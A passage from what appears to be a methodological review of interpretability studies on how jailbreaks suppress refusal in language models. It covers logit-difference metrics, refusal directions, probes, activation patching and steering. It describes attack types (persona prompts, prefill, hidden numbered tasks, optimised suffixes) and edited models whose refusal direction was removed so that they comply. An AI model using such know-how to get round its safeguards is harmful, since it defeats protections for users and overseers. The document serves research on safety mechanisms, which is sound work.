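The measures described so far all concern a single token. Kumar and Ahuja rely on that token throughout their main results. To check it, they took pairs of prompts in which the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak, and counted how often both responses began with the same word. This happened in 102 of 1,018 pairs for Llama-3.1-8B (10.0%) and 82 of 1,504 for Gemma-2-2B (5.5%). Most attack methods produced few such cases, but a handful produced many, so an experimenter can largely predict where the measure will fail.

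This check shows that the first word usually changes when an attack succeeds. An intervention study also needs evidence that restoring the first token restores the rest of the refusal. Kumar and Ahuja tested this on 50 randomly chosen Llama pairs by applying all 20 of their internal changes, generating full answers and classifying them with the HarmBench classifier. Their method left fewer successful jailbreaks than two earlier methods at every layer tested, which matches the ranking by first token. This agreement supports the comparison between methods, but it doesn't show how often a restored first token led to a complete refusal. Kumar and Ahuja also mention that the classifier tended to label some successful jailbreaks harmless.

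They also describe two failures in detail. In one, a persona prompt led the model to open with a standard refusal and then comply in a second answer, written in character. In the other, the prompt hid the harmful request among several numbered writing tasks, and the answer began with the Roman numeral I, which is the same token as the "I" of "I cannot". The first-token predictions hardly differ in such cases, so a search that tries to reduce the difference has almost nothing to reduce. They also count these answers as refusals when calculating the refusal rate, because they check only whether the first token matches the one that opened the model's original refusal.

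Arditi and colleagues report similar cases in models whose refusal they had disabled. A response from an edited Qwen 72B began with a statement that, as an AI, it could not help with an illegal break-in, and then outlined the steps. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama-3 70B began its response with "I'm happy to help!" and then explained that the Earth is round. The refusal set for Llama-3 contains only "I", so this opening counts toward refusal.

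Prefill makes the logit difference useless at the usual first-token position, because the attack leaves every state up to that position unchanged. In the invented example, the difference would stay at +3.2 even though the model complied. An experimenter can measure at the end of the forced text instead, but a refusal there would probably not begin with "I cannot". It might begin with "However", or with a full stop that ends the forced sentence before the model refuses, so the experimenter needs a new set of refusal tokens for that position or has to read the full answer.

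### Measuring at every token of the answer

Kumar and Ahuja suggest extending their objective to the first several tokens. Cheng and colleagues measure the entire answer, though they studied steering rather than jailbreak prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, they added a refusal vector to the internal states to make the model refuse harmless requests, or subtracted it to make the model answer harmful ones. They wanted to know which connections between components carried the effect.

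They began with requests where steering reversed the model's behaviour, and recorded the answer that the steered model gave. Then they fed that answer, token by token, to the model with and without steering. Both runs read identical text at every position and differ only in their internal states. At each position they took the token that each run ranked highest and computed:

m = z(steered run's top token) − z(unsteered run's top token)

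For each connection, Cheng and colleagues estimated how much m would rise if the unsteered run received that connection's value from the steered run. They used gradients because Qwen alone has 195,865 connections. They left out positions where both runs chose the same token, since m is zero there, and averaged over the rest. In Gemma, the runs disagreed at 40,473 of 153,896 positions, or about a quarter. They also repeated the procedure with the unsteered model's answers as the text.

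This gave them a ranking of connections from which to build a circuit C. To test the circuit, they steered the model but held every connection outside C at its unsteered value, and calculated the share of the effect that survived:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here M stands for all the connections and ∅ for none. About 10% of the connections in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen were enough to reach 85%. The connections left out of the circuit had almost no effect by themselves, and random circuits twice the size recovered less than 10%. In Gemma and Llama, steering vectors derived in three different ways were not very similar, but their circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and each circuit worked for the other vectors.

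The method no longer depends on the opening word, but m compares steered with unsteered text, and late in a long answer the two may differ in wording that has little to do with refusal. Long answers also contribute more positions. In the paper's counts for Llama's main steering vector, 14,351 of 15,994 answer positions came from compliant answers, because Llama's refusals are very short. To check their choice of score, Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis with the two-sided KL measure, and the resulting circuits were about equally faithful.

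The design would need some adjustment for jailbreaks. An experimenter can give the model the same answer after a plain request and after its jailbroken version, then compare the scores at each position in the answer. But the two prompts differ, so the model's internal states on them don't match up token by token the way they do in steering.

Cheng and colleagues then tested full answers directly by freezing parts of the attention step while the steered model wrote. When they held every head's attention weights at their unsteered values, so that steering couldn't change where the heads copied from, steering lost only 8.83% of its effect on average. The largest loss was in Llama, where compliance with harmful requests fell from 85% to 70%. When they froze the information that the heads copied, steering lost 64% of its effect. The suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied in Qwen 1.8B appeared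 to work through the attention weights instead, by drawing attention away from the request. If both accounts are right, a steering vector and a suffix can shift the same logit difference toward compliance through different parts of the attention mechanism.

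## Projections: measuring harm and refusal signals inside the model

To test the suppression and disconnection theories, researchers need to measure the harm and refusal signals separately, which a logit difference can't do. They usually find a direction for each signal in the residual stream and measure how far an activation lies along it.

### Computing a direction and reading a state

Take some requests that the model refuses and some that it answers. Record the state x for each request at one layer and one token position, average the states within each set, subtract, and scale the result to length one:

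r = mean(x, refused) − mean(x, answered)

r̂ = r / ‖r‖

The subtraction matters because much of a state is common to all prompts. As a control, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses the average refusal state without subtracting anything, and that state points to tokens that are generic sentence openers, such as "The" and "There".

The projection of a new state on the direction is a sum of products:

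p(x) = r̂ · x

In an invented example, each state has three numbers instead of thousands. The states for refused requests average (3, 4, 1), and those for answered requests average (0, 0, 1). The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The third number gets no weight because it is the same in both averages. A new state (4, 3, 2) projects to 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8, close to the refused average, which projects to 5.

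The state (4, 3, 12) also projects to 4.8. But many papers report the cosine instead, which divides the projection by the length of the state:

cos(x, r̂) = (r̂ · x) / ‖x‖

The two states have lengths of about 5.39 and 13, so their cosines with the refusal direction are 0.89 and 0.37. If an attack moved the model from the first state to the second, a chart of cosines would show the refusal signal falling by more than half, even though the component along that direction hadn't changed.

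The cosine is still useful because most current chat models rescale a state to a standard size before an attention step or an MLP reads it. When the rest of the state grows, the refusal component makes up a smaller share of that input. It is best to report both numbers. Arditi and colleagues plotted cosines in their suffix experiment, and cosines alone can't show whether the refusal component shrank or the rest of the state grew. However, they also found that the leading heads wrote less along the refusal direction, which suggests that the component did shrink.

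The zero point is arbitrary too. Adding 10 to the first number of every state in the example would leave the direction unchanged, but the answered requests would then project to 6 and the refused ones to 11. Interpreting a projection therefore requires reference values from the same model, layer and position. One option is to report the projection as a share of the distance from the answered average to the refused average, which is 4.8 / 5 = 96% for both states above.

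### Where to measure

Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the request, which gives 160 places to compute a direction. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate at every such place in each model, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They then used 32 more requests of each kind to select the candidate whose removal reduced refusal most. To qualify, a candidate also had to make the model refuse harmless requests when added and pass a KL-divergence check for side effects. They excluded the last fifth of the layers. A direction from those layers may do little more than raise the score of an opening token such as "I", so projecting onto it would mostly repeat the logit difference.

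The selected layer ranged from about a quarter to more than three quarters of the way through the network. The selected position was the last template token in nine of the 13 models and an earlier one in the other four. "The refusal direction" is thus the direction selected by a search, and its layer and token position may differ considerably between two models. Arditi and colleagues say that their method relies on several heuristics and is probably not optimal, and they present the result as an existence proof.

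The token position where a direction is extracted can also change what it represents. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes how Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction at the request and a refusal direction at the template tokens after it. If a paper reports on a "safety direction" without giving the position, the term could refer to either one.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) measures cosines at the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B but four tokens earlier in Llama-3.1-8B. Each position may be right for its model, but a difference between the two sets of cosines then reflects the token position as well as the model.

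An experimenter who looks in so many places can also find a striking change by chance. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) guards against this by computing its direction from 64 scenes, each worded as a statement and as a question, and fixing that direction before analysing 13 separate test cases.

### What the two sets of requests differ in

A difference in means picks up everything that differs on average between the two sets of requests. Arditi and colleagues sorted their requests by whether they were harmful, not by whether the model refused them. The harmful ones came from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, so the sets also differ in topic, tone and source. Because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests, harm and refusal coincide almost perfectly, and averaging over these sets cannot separate them.

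*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* and *Question, Then Affirm* sort prompts by whether the model refused. This matches the name "refusal direction" better, but it changes little if almost all the refused prompts are harmful. To separate harm from refusal, a researcher needs harmful requests that the model answers or harmless ones that it refuses.

Kwon looked for such requests in XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless questions with alarming wording, such as how to kill a Python process. The directions for harmful content and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in the deeper layers, and Kwon concluded that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. He later withdrew that conclusion. The mismatch between harm and refusal in this data came mostly from the model refusing harmless questions that sounded dangerous, so the "refusal" direction partly reflected alarming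 wording.

His later contrast is better controlled. He gave a model harmful requests with a weak forced opening, and it refused 41 and answered 29. All the requests were harmful and had the same opening, so the difference between the two groups has more to do with the decision to refuse, although topic and severity could still vary.

The measured direction also depends on what is subtracted. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) compares the main direction in which alignment training shifts a model's activations with a refusal direction computed using Arditi and colleagues' method. Without subtraction, the cosine between the two is only 0.18 to 0.37 across three models. Subtracting the shift common to all prompts raises it to 0.77 in Llama and 0.86 in Gemma, but only to 0.50 in Qwen. A researcher who skipped this step might conclude that training had not created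 a refusal direction, when the larger common shift was hiding it.

### Trained probes and autoencoder features

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on recorded states. The usual kind is logistic regression:

P(harmful | x) = σ(w · x + b)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training adjusts w and b until the formula separates the labelled examples as well as possible. The probe also uses a single direction, w, but training chooses it to separate individual examples rather than to join two averages.

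The difference in means and the direction a linear probe learns can differ. Suppose a state has two numbers, and the averages for harmful and harmless requests differ by 1 on each. Within each group, the first number has variance 9 and the second has variance 1. The difference in means weights them equally. If the numbers vary independently and follow a bell curve, the best linear classifier weights each by its difference divided by its variance, which gives 1/9 and 1. The cosine between the two directions is 0.78. A probe can also put weight on a number that has the same average in both groups if that helps cancel noise in another number, so a large weight doesn't show that the model stores information about harm there.

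*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* contrasts refusals with wrong answers. The difference-in-means direction and the probe direction at the same layer had a cosine of 0.46. Two random directions in that space would have a cosine of about 0.02, so the measured directions are clearly related, but an experiment that uses one may not reproduce a result obtained with the other.

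Probes also depend on the phrasing of their training examples. Kwon trained one that almost perfectly separated harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark from Alpaca's harmless ones. Its average score was 0.97 on harmful requests in AdvBench's style but only 0.49 on the unsafe requests in XSTest, which are worded differently. It still scored XSTest's harmless questions lower, at 0.21 on average, so it was responding to more than alarming vocabulary. Training on a second source of harmful requests made the probe more sensitive, but it then flagged 64% of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 12%. This is a serious problem for studying jailbreaks because a roleplay wrapper or a cipher changes the phrasing. The probe's score may fall because the text differs from the training examples, even if the model represents the harm as strongly as before.

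Kwon also used a probe to argue that there is no single refusal direction. On the 41 refused and 29 answered requests, the best difference-in-means direction at any layer and early position reached an AUC of 0.73, meaning that a randomly chosen refused case scored above a randomly chosen answered one 73% of the time. A linear probe reached about 0.85, and he concluded that the decision is spread over several directions. But a linear probe also ranks cases along a single direction, w, so the gap shows that the difference in means wasn't the best single direction, not that refusal needs more than one. Seventy cases are also very few for fitting a probe to states of more than 1,500 numbers.

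Sparse autoencoder features offer a third way to measure. Researchers train the autoencoder without refusal labels, then look for features that are active more often when the model refuses. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, scored each feature j by

Δⱼ = (share of refused harmful requests with j active) − (share of answered harmless requests with j active)

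and kept the ten highest for each kind of refusal. The advantage is that people can inspect the features one by one, and may find that one responds to illegal content and another to questions about the model's body. However, choosing features by Δ brings back the problem of what else differs between the two sets.

The readings also differ from projections because the autoencoders that Joad and colleagues used set a feature to zero whenever its input falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 3, lowering the input from 3.2 to 2.9 changes the feature from 3.2 to 0. A very small change in the state may therefore be enough to make a feature disappear under attack.

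The difference in means seems the best starting point for tracking a signal during an attack, because it is simple and has little room to overfit. Probes are better for detecting harmful requests of a known kind. Features are most useful for breaking a direction into components, a need that becomes clear when researchers compute refusal directions for several kinds of refusal.

### One direction or several

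Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusals of hateful requests, questions too incomplete to answer, and tasks the model can't do. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals grouped together, separate from those for missing information or abilities.

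Joad and colleagues computed ten of the 11 directions by subtracting the average for the same pool of harmless requests, which can produce moderate cosines by itself. Suppose the averages for two kinds of refused request and for the harmless pool are all equally far apart. They form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions that start from the pool meet at 60 degrees, a cosine of 0.5, even if the two kinds of refusal have nothing in common except being different from the pool. A cosine of 0.5 is therefore no evidence of a shared refusal component. The nearly perpendicular pairs are better evidence that the directions differ, though each average came from only 32 requests, so some of the difference will be noise.

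Adding any of the directions to a model's state made it refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often, and the trade-off between the two was much the same for every direction. The wording of the refusals differed, however. One direction produced refusals stressing that the model isn't human, another produced terse statements of confusion, and others produced moral or legal objections. At the strengths used in the main comparison, the models refused nearly everything in most cases, so similar refusal rates were almost guaranteed. The differences in wording are harder to explain if all the directions represent the same thing.

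The autoencoder analysis suggests how this could happen. Some features recurred across many kinds of refusal, but more appeared in only one or a few. Joad and colleagues also rebuilt each direction from its own top features, and the results had average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals. They take this as a sign that the directions use largely the same features, but rebuilding each direction accurately from its own list can't show that the lists overlap. The evidence for a shared core comes from counting the recurring features.

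*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a tighter design to compare refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety. Son and colleagues built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. One template asks how to find a target's phone number. In the knowledge version, the target doesn't exist or can't be verified, and in the safety version, it is real and sensitive. Each version has its own control, which replaces the target with one the model can properly help with. They kept only sets where all six of their models refused the knowledge and safety prompts and answered both controls.

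Subtracting each control from its partner gives one direction for each kind of refusal, without a shared pool of controls that would raise the cosine between them. That cosine was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where the two directions agreed most. This is good evidence of a shared component, though choosing the best layer biases the number upward. Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on the line halfway between them. These projections can be calculated from the cosines, so they are not additional evidence, and even two perpendicular directions would score 0.71.

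A probe trained on safety refusals classified the knowledge prompts with 81–86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals classified the safety prompts with only 58–63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on the shared component. The probe's threshold may instead have failed to transfer. If a probe classifies anything above 5 as a refusal, and safety prompts project to 4 when refused and 2 when answered, it would label them all as answered even though its direction separates them perfectly. Reporting AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, would help distinguish these explanations.

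They also found that the part specific to knowledge refusals stayed near zero through most of the network and grew sharply in the last layers. They describe the model as first committing to refusal and then specifying the grounds. But they measured raw projections, and states usually get longer from layer to layer, so some of the late growth may reflect that increase in length. Cosines, which don't depend on length, would be a useful check.

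Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, started from the behaviour instead of from two averages. They used gradient descent to search for directions that cause refusal when added and prevent it when removed, with little effect on harmless requests. They then looked for whole cones of such directions:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and not all of them zero

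The basis directions b are perpendicular to one another, and every mixture of them with non-negative weights is supposed to control refusal. Negative weights are excluded because they could push against refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, and checked each cone with 256 randomly drawn directions. The weakest of these directions became less effective as dimensions were added, especially in smaller models, so five isn't a sharp limit.

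Perpendicular directions needn't be separate mechanisms. Removing one direction from a state leaves its projection on a perpendicular direction unchanged at that layer, but later layers compute new outputs from the altered state. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed the difference-in-means direction, the state's cosine with a perpendicular refusal direction fell in later layers. Removing the perpendicular direction likewise lowered the cosine with the difference-in-means direction. They therefore set a stricter test, called representational independence, in which removing either direction must leave the state's cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions came close to passing, and removing more of them together weakened refusal further. However, they trained all the directions toward the same target answers, which they had generated using the difference-in-means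 direction, and they acknowledge that shared targets may limit how distinct the mechanisms are.

An unchanged value for a single projection during an attack therefore doesn't prove that refusal is intact. In the invented example, the states (4, 3, 2) and (4, 3, 12) both project to 4.8 on (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the third axis were also a refusal direction, the states would differ by 10 along it, and this projection would not show the difference.

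### Why a fall in the projection is not yet a mechanism

Kwon found a large change in a projection, but a simple control undermined the obvious interpretation. He measured states at the start of the answer along the direction of his harm probe, which is not a refusal direction. For harmful requests with no attack, the projection was 2.80 and the model refused. With a prefill that agreed to help, it was 0.22 and the model complied. Without the control, the attack would seem to have erased the harm signal at the moment of decision.

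Kwon then forced the model to begin its replies to the same harmful requests with harmless text. The projection was −0.11 with an opening that offered a poem and −0.82 with one that introduced a fun fact, the latter well below the value under the attack. He concludes that the projection reflects the content of the forced text at the position where he measured it, and he treats the original drop only as an illustration.

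The control rules out using the size of the fall in the projection to measure the attack's effect. The poem opening lowered the projection further than the attack but led to no harmful instructions, while 47% of answers under the attack contained them. The control doesn't show that the model can refuse when the projection is low, because the model rarely refused after the harmless openings either (0–7% of the time). The measurement is also mismatched, because Kwon trained the probe on states at the last prompt token but applied it to states at the start of an answer.

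A better comparison puts the same forced opening on harmful and harmless requests and looks at the gap between them. Here are some invented projections:

| Request | No forced opening | Forced opening |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5 | 2 |
| Harmless | 0 | −3 |
| Gap | 5 | 5 |

The opening lowered the harmful and harmless rows by the same amount, so the state still distinguishes the requests as well as it did before. A reader who looked only at the harmful row could wrongly conclude that the opening had removed 60% of the signal.

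Even this result doesn't establish what caused the model to comply. Later components might respond to the gap, in which case the shift is irrelevant, or they might produce a refusal only when the projection is above a threshold such as 3, in which case the shift stopped the model from refusing. Both possibilities give the same projections, so to tell them apart, an experimenter has to restore the harmful request's projection to 5 while keeping the forced opening in place, and see whether the model refuses.

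## Interventions: testing whether an internal signal causes refusal

If a model refuses again when an experimenter restores a signal to its level for the plain request, the attack probably worked partly by lowering that signal. The strength of this evidence depends on the controls, because changing a model's internal state can cause refusals for reasons unrelated to the signal.

### What the experimenter records and changes

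Activation patching copies an internal state from one run into another. To test a single attention head in the burglary example, an experimenter would:

1. run the plain request, which the model refuses, and record the head's output at the last assistant-start token;
2. run the attacked request, which the model answers;
3. run the attacked request again, overwrite the head's output with the recorded one, and let the later layers compute from there;
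4. compare the logit differences of the three runs.

The usual summary is recovery, the share of the gap between the attacked and plain runs that the patch closes: (patched − attacked) / (plain − attacked). If the patch raises the attacked run's logit difference from −3.6 to +1.0, and the plain run's is +3.2, recovery is 4.6 / 6.8, or about 0.68. The same formula works with refusal rates in full answers.

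A patch can only reveal components whose output differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Patching between them finds where the model handles the landmark, but misses any component that responds the same way to both. This matters for the disconnection theory because, if the harm signal is equally strong in the plain and attacked runs, swapping it between them changes nothing, even if refusal depends on it entirely.

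Other interventions avoid that problem or answer narrower questions.

| Intervention | Recorded beforehand | Changed during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Nothing, or a component's average output | Set the output to zero or to its average, or remove the part of a state along a direction |
| Steering | A direction | Add a fixed amount of the direction to the states |
| Path patching | What one component would receive if an earlier one changed | Give that component the changed input and leave the other routes alone |
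| Attention knockout | Nothing, except to build a control | Stop some positions from attending to others |

Ablating a direction r̂ from a state x, and steering along it with strength α, are simple sums:

ablation: x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

steering: x′ = x + α r̂

Replacing a component's output with its average is slightly better than setting it to zero, because zero is an arbitrary value. Steering adds the same amount to the model's internal state regardless of what the state already contains, so it can push a signal far beyond the level it has on a plain request.

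The effect of steering also depends on which token positions are steered. Kwon added the direction of his harm probe to Qwen2.5-1.5B under a prefill attack. When he added it only at the answer's positions, including the forced opening, the model refused 48% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones. When he added it at every position, the rates rose to 58% and 40%. He suggests that steering the prompt's tokens makes the model treat a harmless request as harmful.

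Path patching separates the routes by which one component affects the answer. An attention head may affect the final scores directly or through a later MLP, and an ordinary patch changes both routes. To isolate the route through the MLP, an experimenter computes the input the MLP would receive if the head were restored and gives the MLP that input. Every other component that receives the head's output keeps the input it had during the attack.

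Kwon's results show why it can be useful to test a specific path as well as inject a signal. He first added the average difference between plain and attacked MLP outputs to the early part of an attacked answer, which raised the refusal rate from 3% to 47%. He then used a path patch that gave the MLPs the inputs they would have had if the early answer had not attended to the forced opening, and left everything else as it was under the attack. The probability of complying tokens fell by 21 percentage points, compared with 7 in a control, but the probability of refusing tokens rose by only about a quarter of a point. So injecting information from the MLP outputs can restore refusal, but this route from the forced opening did little to suppress it. However, the two experiments used different measures, and Kwon notes that the path patch could miss a refusal that takes several tokens to build up.

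Attention knockout reduces the weights that a head assigns to selected earlier positions. The experimenter multiplies those weights by 1 − λ, and the model then rescales all the head's weights so that they add up to one. With λ = 1, the head gives the selected positions no attention. If a head gives 10% of its attention to the forced opening, λ = 0.5 leaves about 5.3%.

Kwon cut the links from the first nine generated tokens to the forced opening, and refusals rose from 3% to 24%. As a control, he removed an equal amount of attention from other prompt tokens, and the model refused 1% of requests. He matched the amount of attention because the forced opening received only about 8% of it and some template tokens received far more, so cutting the same number of tokens elsewhere could have been a much bigger change. Cutting the links from later answer tokens to the forced opening had almost no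 effect (4% refusals). The cuts could not affect the first generated token, because the model computes the scores for that token at the last token of the forced opening, before any cut applies. The experiment therefore tests only how compliance continues after that token.

### Restoring refusal and removing it

The steps above restore a plain-request state in the attacked run, which tests whether that state is sufficient to bring refusal back while the rest of the attack stays in place. The experimenter can also impose an attacked state on the plain run to test whether the original state was necessary for refusal. If the model then complies, the attack's change at that one place is enough to produce compliance without the attack prompt.

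The two tests can disagree. Suppose an attack silences two heads that help to produce refusal:

| How the heads produce refusal | Restore one head in the attacked run | Impose one head's attacked output on the plain run |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal needs both | Model still complies | Model complies |
| Either is enough | Model refuses | Model still refuses |

If refusal requires two heads together, an experimenter who only restores heads one at a time would miss both. Imposing attacked outputs on one head at a time would also miss both if either head is enough to cause refusal. *How to use and interpret activation patching* makes this point with logic gates and recommends treating restoring and imposing as different experiments.

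Imposing also helps with a weakness of restoring. A strong push toward refusal can make the model refuse even if the attack never weakened the refusal signal, as in the toy model of a continuation attack. The refusal signal then has the same value in both runs, so imposing the attacked value on the plain run changes nothing, and the suppression theory fails the test.

High recovery doesn't always show where the attack acts, because a patched state already includes the effects of everything before it. For example, the logits depend only on the final position's state after the last layer, so copying that whole state from the plain run gives a recovery of exactly 1 for the first token, whatever the attack did. Experimenters therefore patch one layer at a time to find where recovery first becomes high, then patch individual heads and MLPs around that point.

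### Prompts that don't line up

In the landmark example, each token in one sentence has a counterpart in the other. But a plain request might be a dozen tokens long and its roleplay version three hundred, so most of the roleplay tokens have no counterpart.

The simplest solution is to patch only at the assistant-start tokens, which are identical in both prompts. But later answer tokens can still attend to the unpatched attack, so the model might begin to refuse and then comply. Experimenters who use this method should therefore read full answers as well as first-token scores.

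Researchers can also build a comparison prompt that is closer to the jailbreak prompt. The random suffix in Arditi and colleagues' experiment had the same length as the optimised one, so the positions in the two prompts match exactly. Chowdhury and colleagues took their replacement outputs from a roleplay prompt that lacked one component. With such pairs, a patch also carries over fewer irrelevant differences, such as one prompt being a story.

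Experimenters can also patch only part of a state, by setting its projection on one direction to its value in the plain request, or use an average over many requests. Neither method requires matching tokens one by one. Kumar and Ahuja instead stretch or shorten the plain request's sequence of states to match the jailbreak's length.

Prefill attacks are harder to test this way. The prompt is the same in the attacked and plain runs, so it contains no changed state to restore, and the forced opening of the answer has no counterpart in the plain run. The experimenter has to insert a state taken from elsewhere into the answer, so a control that inserts an unrelated state is especially important.

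### Full recovery from a harmless request

When Kwon gave Qwen2.5-1.5B harmful requests with a forced opening, the model refused at most 7% of them. He then replaced the whole state at the start of the answer with the average state from the end of plain harmful prompts. With this change, the model refused 100% of the requests at three of the four layers he tested and 97% at the fourth. This looks like near-perfect evidence that the attack works by removing a harm signal and that restoring it restores refusal.

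Kwon then repeated the patch with the average state from harmless prompts. The refusal rate at each layer was the same as before, including the 97%. In Phi-3-mini, both patches produced 100% refusal at every layer. The effect therefore did not depend on the inserted state coming from harmful requests. Kwon calls it generic disruption, meaning that overwriting the state breaks the continuation of the forced opening and the model goes back to refusing.

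The patch may have reset the model rather than disrupted it. Both averages came from the end of a prompt, where the model is about to begin an answer. The patch may have returned the model to that point with the harmful request still in its context, and the model may then have refused for the usual reasons. Inserting a state from the middle of an unrelated answer would help distinguish a reset from disruption. Under either interpretation, the original result provides no evidence about harm in particular.

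A harmless-request state is a better control than a random state of the same size because it shares nearly everything with the harmful-request state except the property under test. A random state might not have exposed the problem.

Kwon went on to try narrower interventions on the same model, each with its own control.

| What he added at the answer | Harmful requests refused | Control | Refused with the control |
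|---|---|---|---|
| The harm direction, at layer 12 | 48% | 24 random directions of the same length | 14% on average, from 0% to 60% |
| The harm direction, at layer 8 | 33% | 24 random directions of the same length | 16% on average, from 0% to 60% |
| The average shift from attacked to refusing states | 74% | A random vector of the same length | 0% |

The random directions were perpendicular to the harm direction. He reports that the harm direction beat their average by 34 points at layer 12 and 17 at layer 8, and that both confidence intervals exclude zero. But the evidence that the harm direction has a special role is weaker than those intervals suggest, because some random directions restored more refusals than it did. At least one did so at layer 12, and four of the 24 did at layer 8. If the harm direction were just another random draw, it would rank fifth or better out of 25 about 20%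 of the time.

The 74% result used much more than one direction. Kwon averaged the model's states over the first half of the answer in plain and attacked runs, subtracted the attacked average from the plain one, and added the difference to new attacked runs. Adding it to harmless requests with the same forced opening raised refusals only from 12% to 18%, so it doesn't make the model refuse everything. He says this intervention passed the control that had undone the whole-state result, but the earlier control used states from harmless requests, while the control for this intervention used a random vector. An equivalent control would compute the plain-minus-attacked difference from harmless requests and add that to attacked runs. If this also restored refusal, the original shift would mainly be undoing the forced opening.

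Controls can also fail in smaller ways, such as when conditions differ in more than one respect. To find which part of the answer matters, Kwon first compared adding the harm direction to all positions with adding it to half of them. The "all" condition included the forced opening and the halves didn't, so the conditions differed in how much was added as well as where. After he fixed this, adding the direction to the first half restored refusal about as often as adding it everywhere (42% and 41%). Adding it to the second half restored refusal 6% of the time, even at double strength.

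### Damage and unnatural states

A patch that damages the model can score well on recovery. The attacked logit difference is negative, so any damage that brings the scores of the refusing and complying tokens closer together raises recovery. If the two tokens have equal scores, recovery in the burglary example is 3.6 / 6.8, or 0.53, although the model no longer favours either answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends checking each token's probability separately for this reason. Reading the full answers is a better check, since a damaged model often writes nonsense.

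One cause of damage is that the patched state may be unlike any the model produces by itself. Combining halves of two states, averaging states, or steering strongly can all do this. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds such states across a wide range of methods, and mentions patching experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15. The unusual part of a state may be harmless if no later component responds to it. But if it sets off a process that normal prompts never trigger, the experiment reveals something the model can do but doesn't do under attack.

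Researchers can look for unusual states by comparing them with normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, records a component's outputs a in normal runs, along with their mean μ and covariance Σ. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a patched output lies from the mean relative to the usual variation in each direction:

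D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

The library flags any distance above 2 by default. That threshold is sensible for a single number, but distances grow with the number of dimensions. If a state has 4,096 numbers and follows a bell curve in every direction, its typical distance is about √4096 = 64, so the default would flag ordinary states. It would be safer to measure the distances of normal states not used to compute μ and Σ, and to flag only patched states whose distances exceed nearly all of these.

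Varying the strength of an intervention is an easier check. In Kwon's experiment, raising the strength of the harm direction from 1 to 1.5 increased refusals of harmful requests from 48% to 74%, and of harmless ones from 12% to 28%. At a strength of 2, the model stopped producing coherent text. The usable range was narrow, so a test at only one strength could have been too weak or too strong.

The choice of comparison prompt can distort the results of a patching experiment. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* reports tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting a prompt push the model into unusual states, and recommends replacing words with similar ones instead.

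### Components that take over

Interventions can also miss real causes. When an experimenter removes a head, later components sometimes replace part of its effect, including some that are normally inactive on the task. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, one study found that they restored about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that contributes +1.0 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.3, and the head would seem much less important than it is.

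*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as part of a wider problem, overdetermination, in which several pathways can each produce the same behaviour on their own. Removing one pathway then has little effect, and different experiments can support different, incomplete explanations.

The experimenter can detect compensation by removing several heads together, or by removing one while holding the later components at their original outputs. Restoring single heads in the attacked run can also reveal a head that is sufficient for refusal, even though the model can still refuse without it in the plain run.

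Kwon removed each of the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one at a time, and no removal lowered the refusal rate. Because a null result like this could mean that the code did nothing, he confirmed that removing a head changed the next-token logits. For the attention knockout, he also checked that an intervention with no targets left the output unchanged. He concludes that no single head is necessary for refusal in this model.

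That conclusion is sound but limited, because he counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, and a yes-or-no measure like this misses partial effects. The experiment therefore can't distinguish heads that don't matter from heads that matter a little or have backups. Removing the first layer's entire attention step did bring the refusal count to zero, but only because the model wrote gibberish.

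### Directions that only work when patched

Patching along a single direction changes much less than replacing a whole state, so it might seem safer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, shows how it can mislead. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden numbers:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

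Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The network ignores h₁, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

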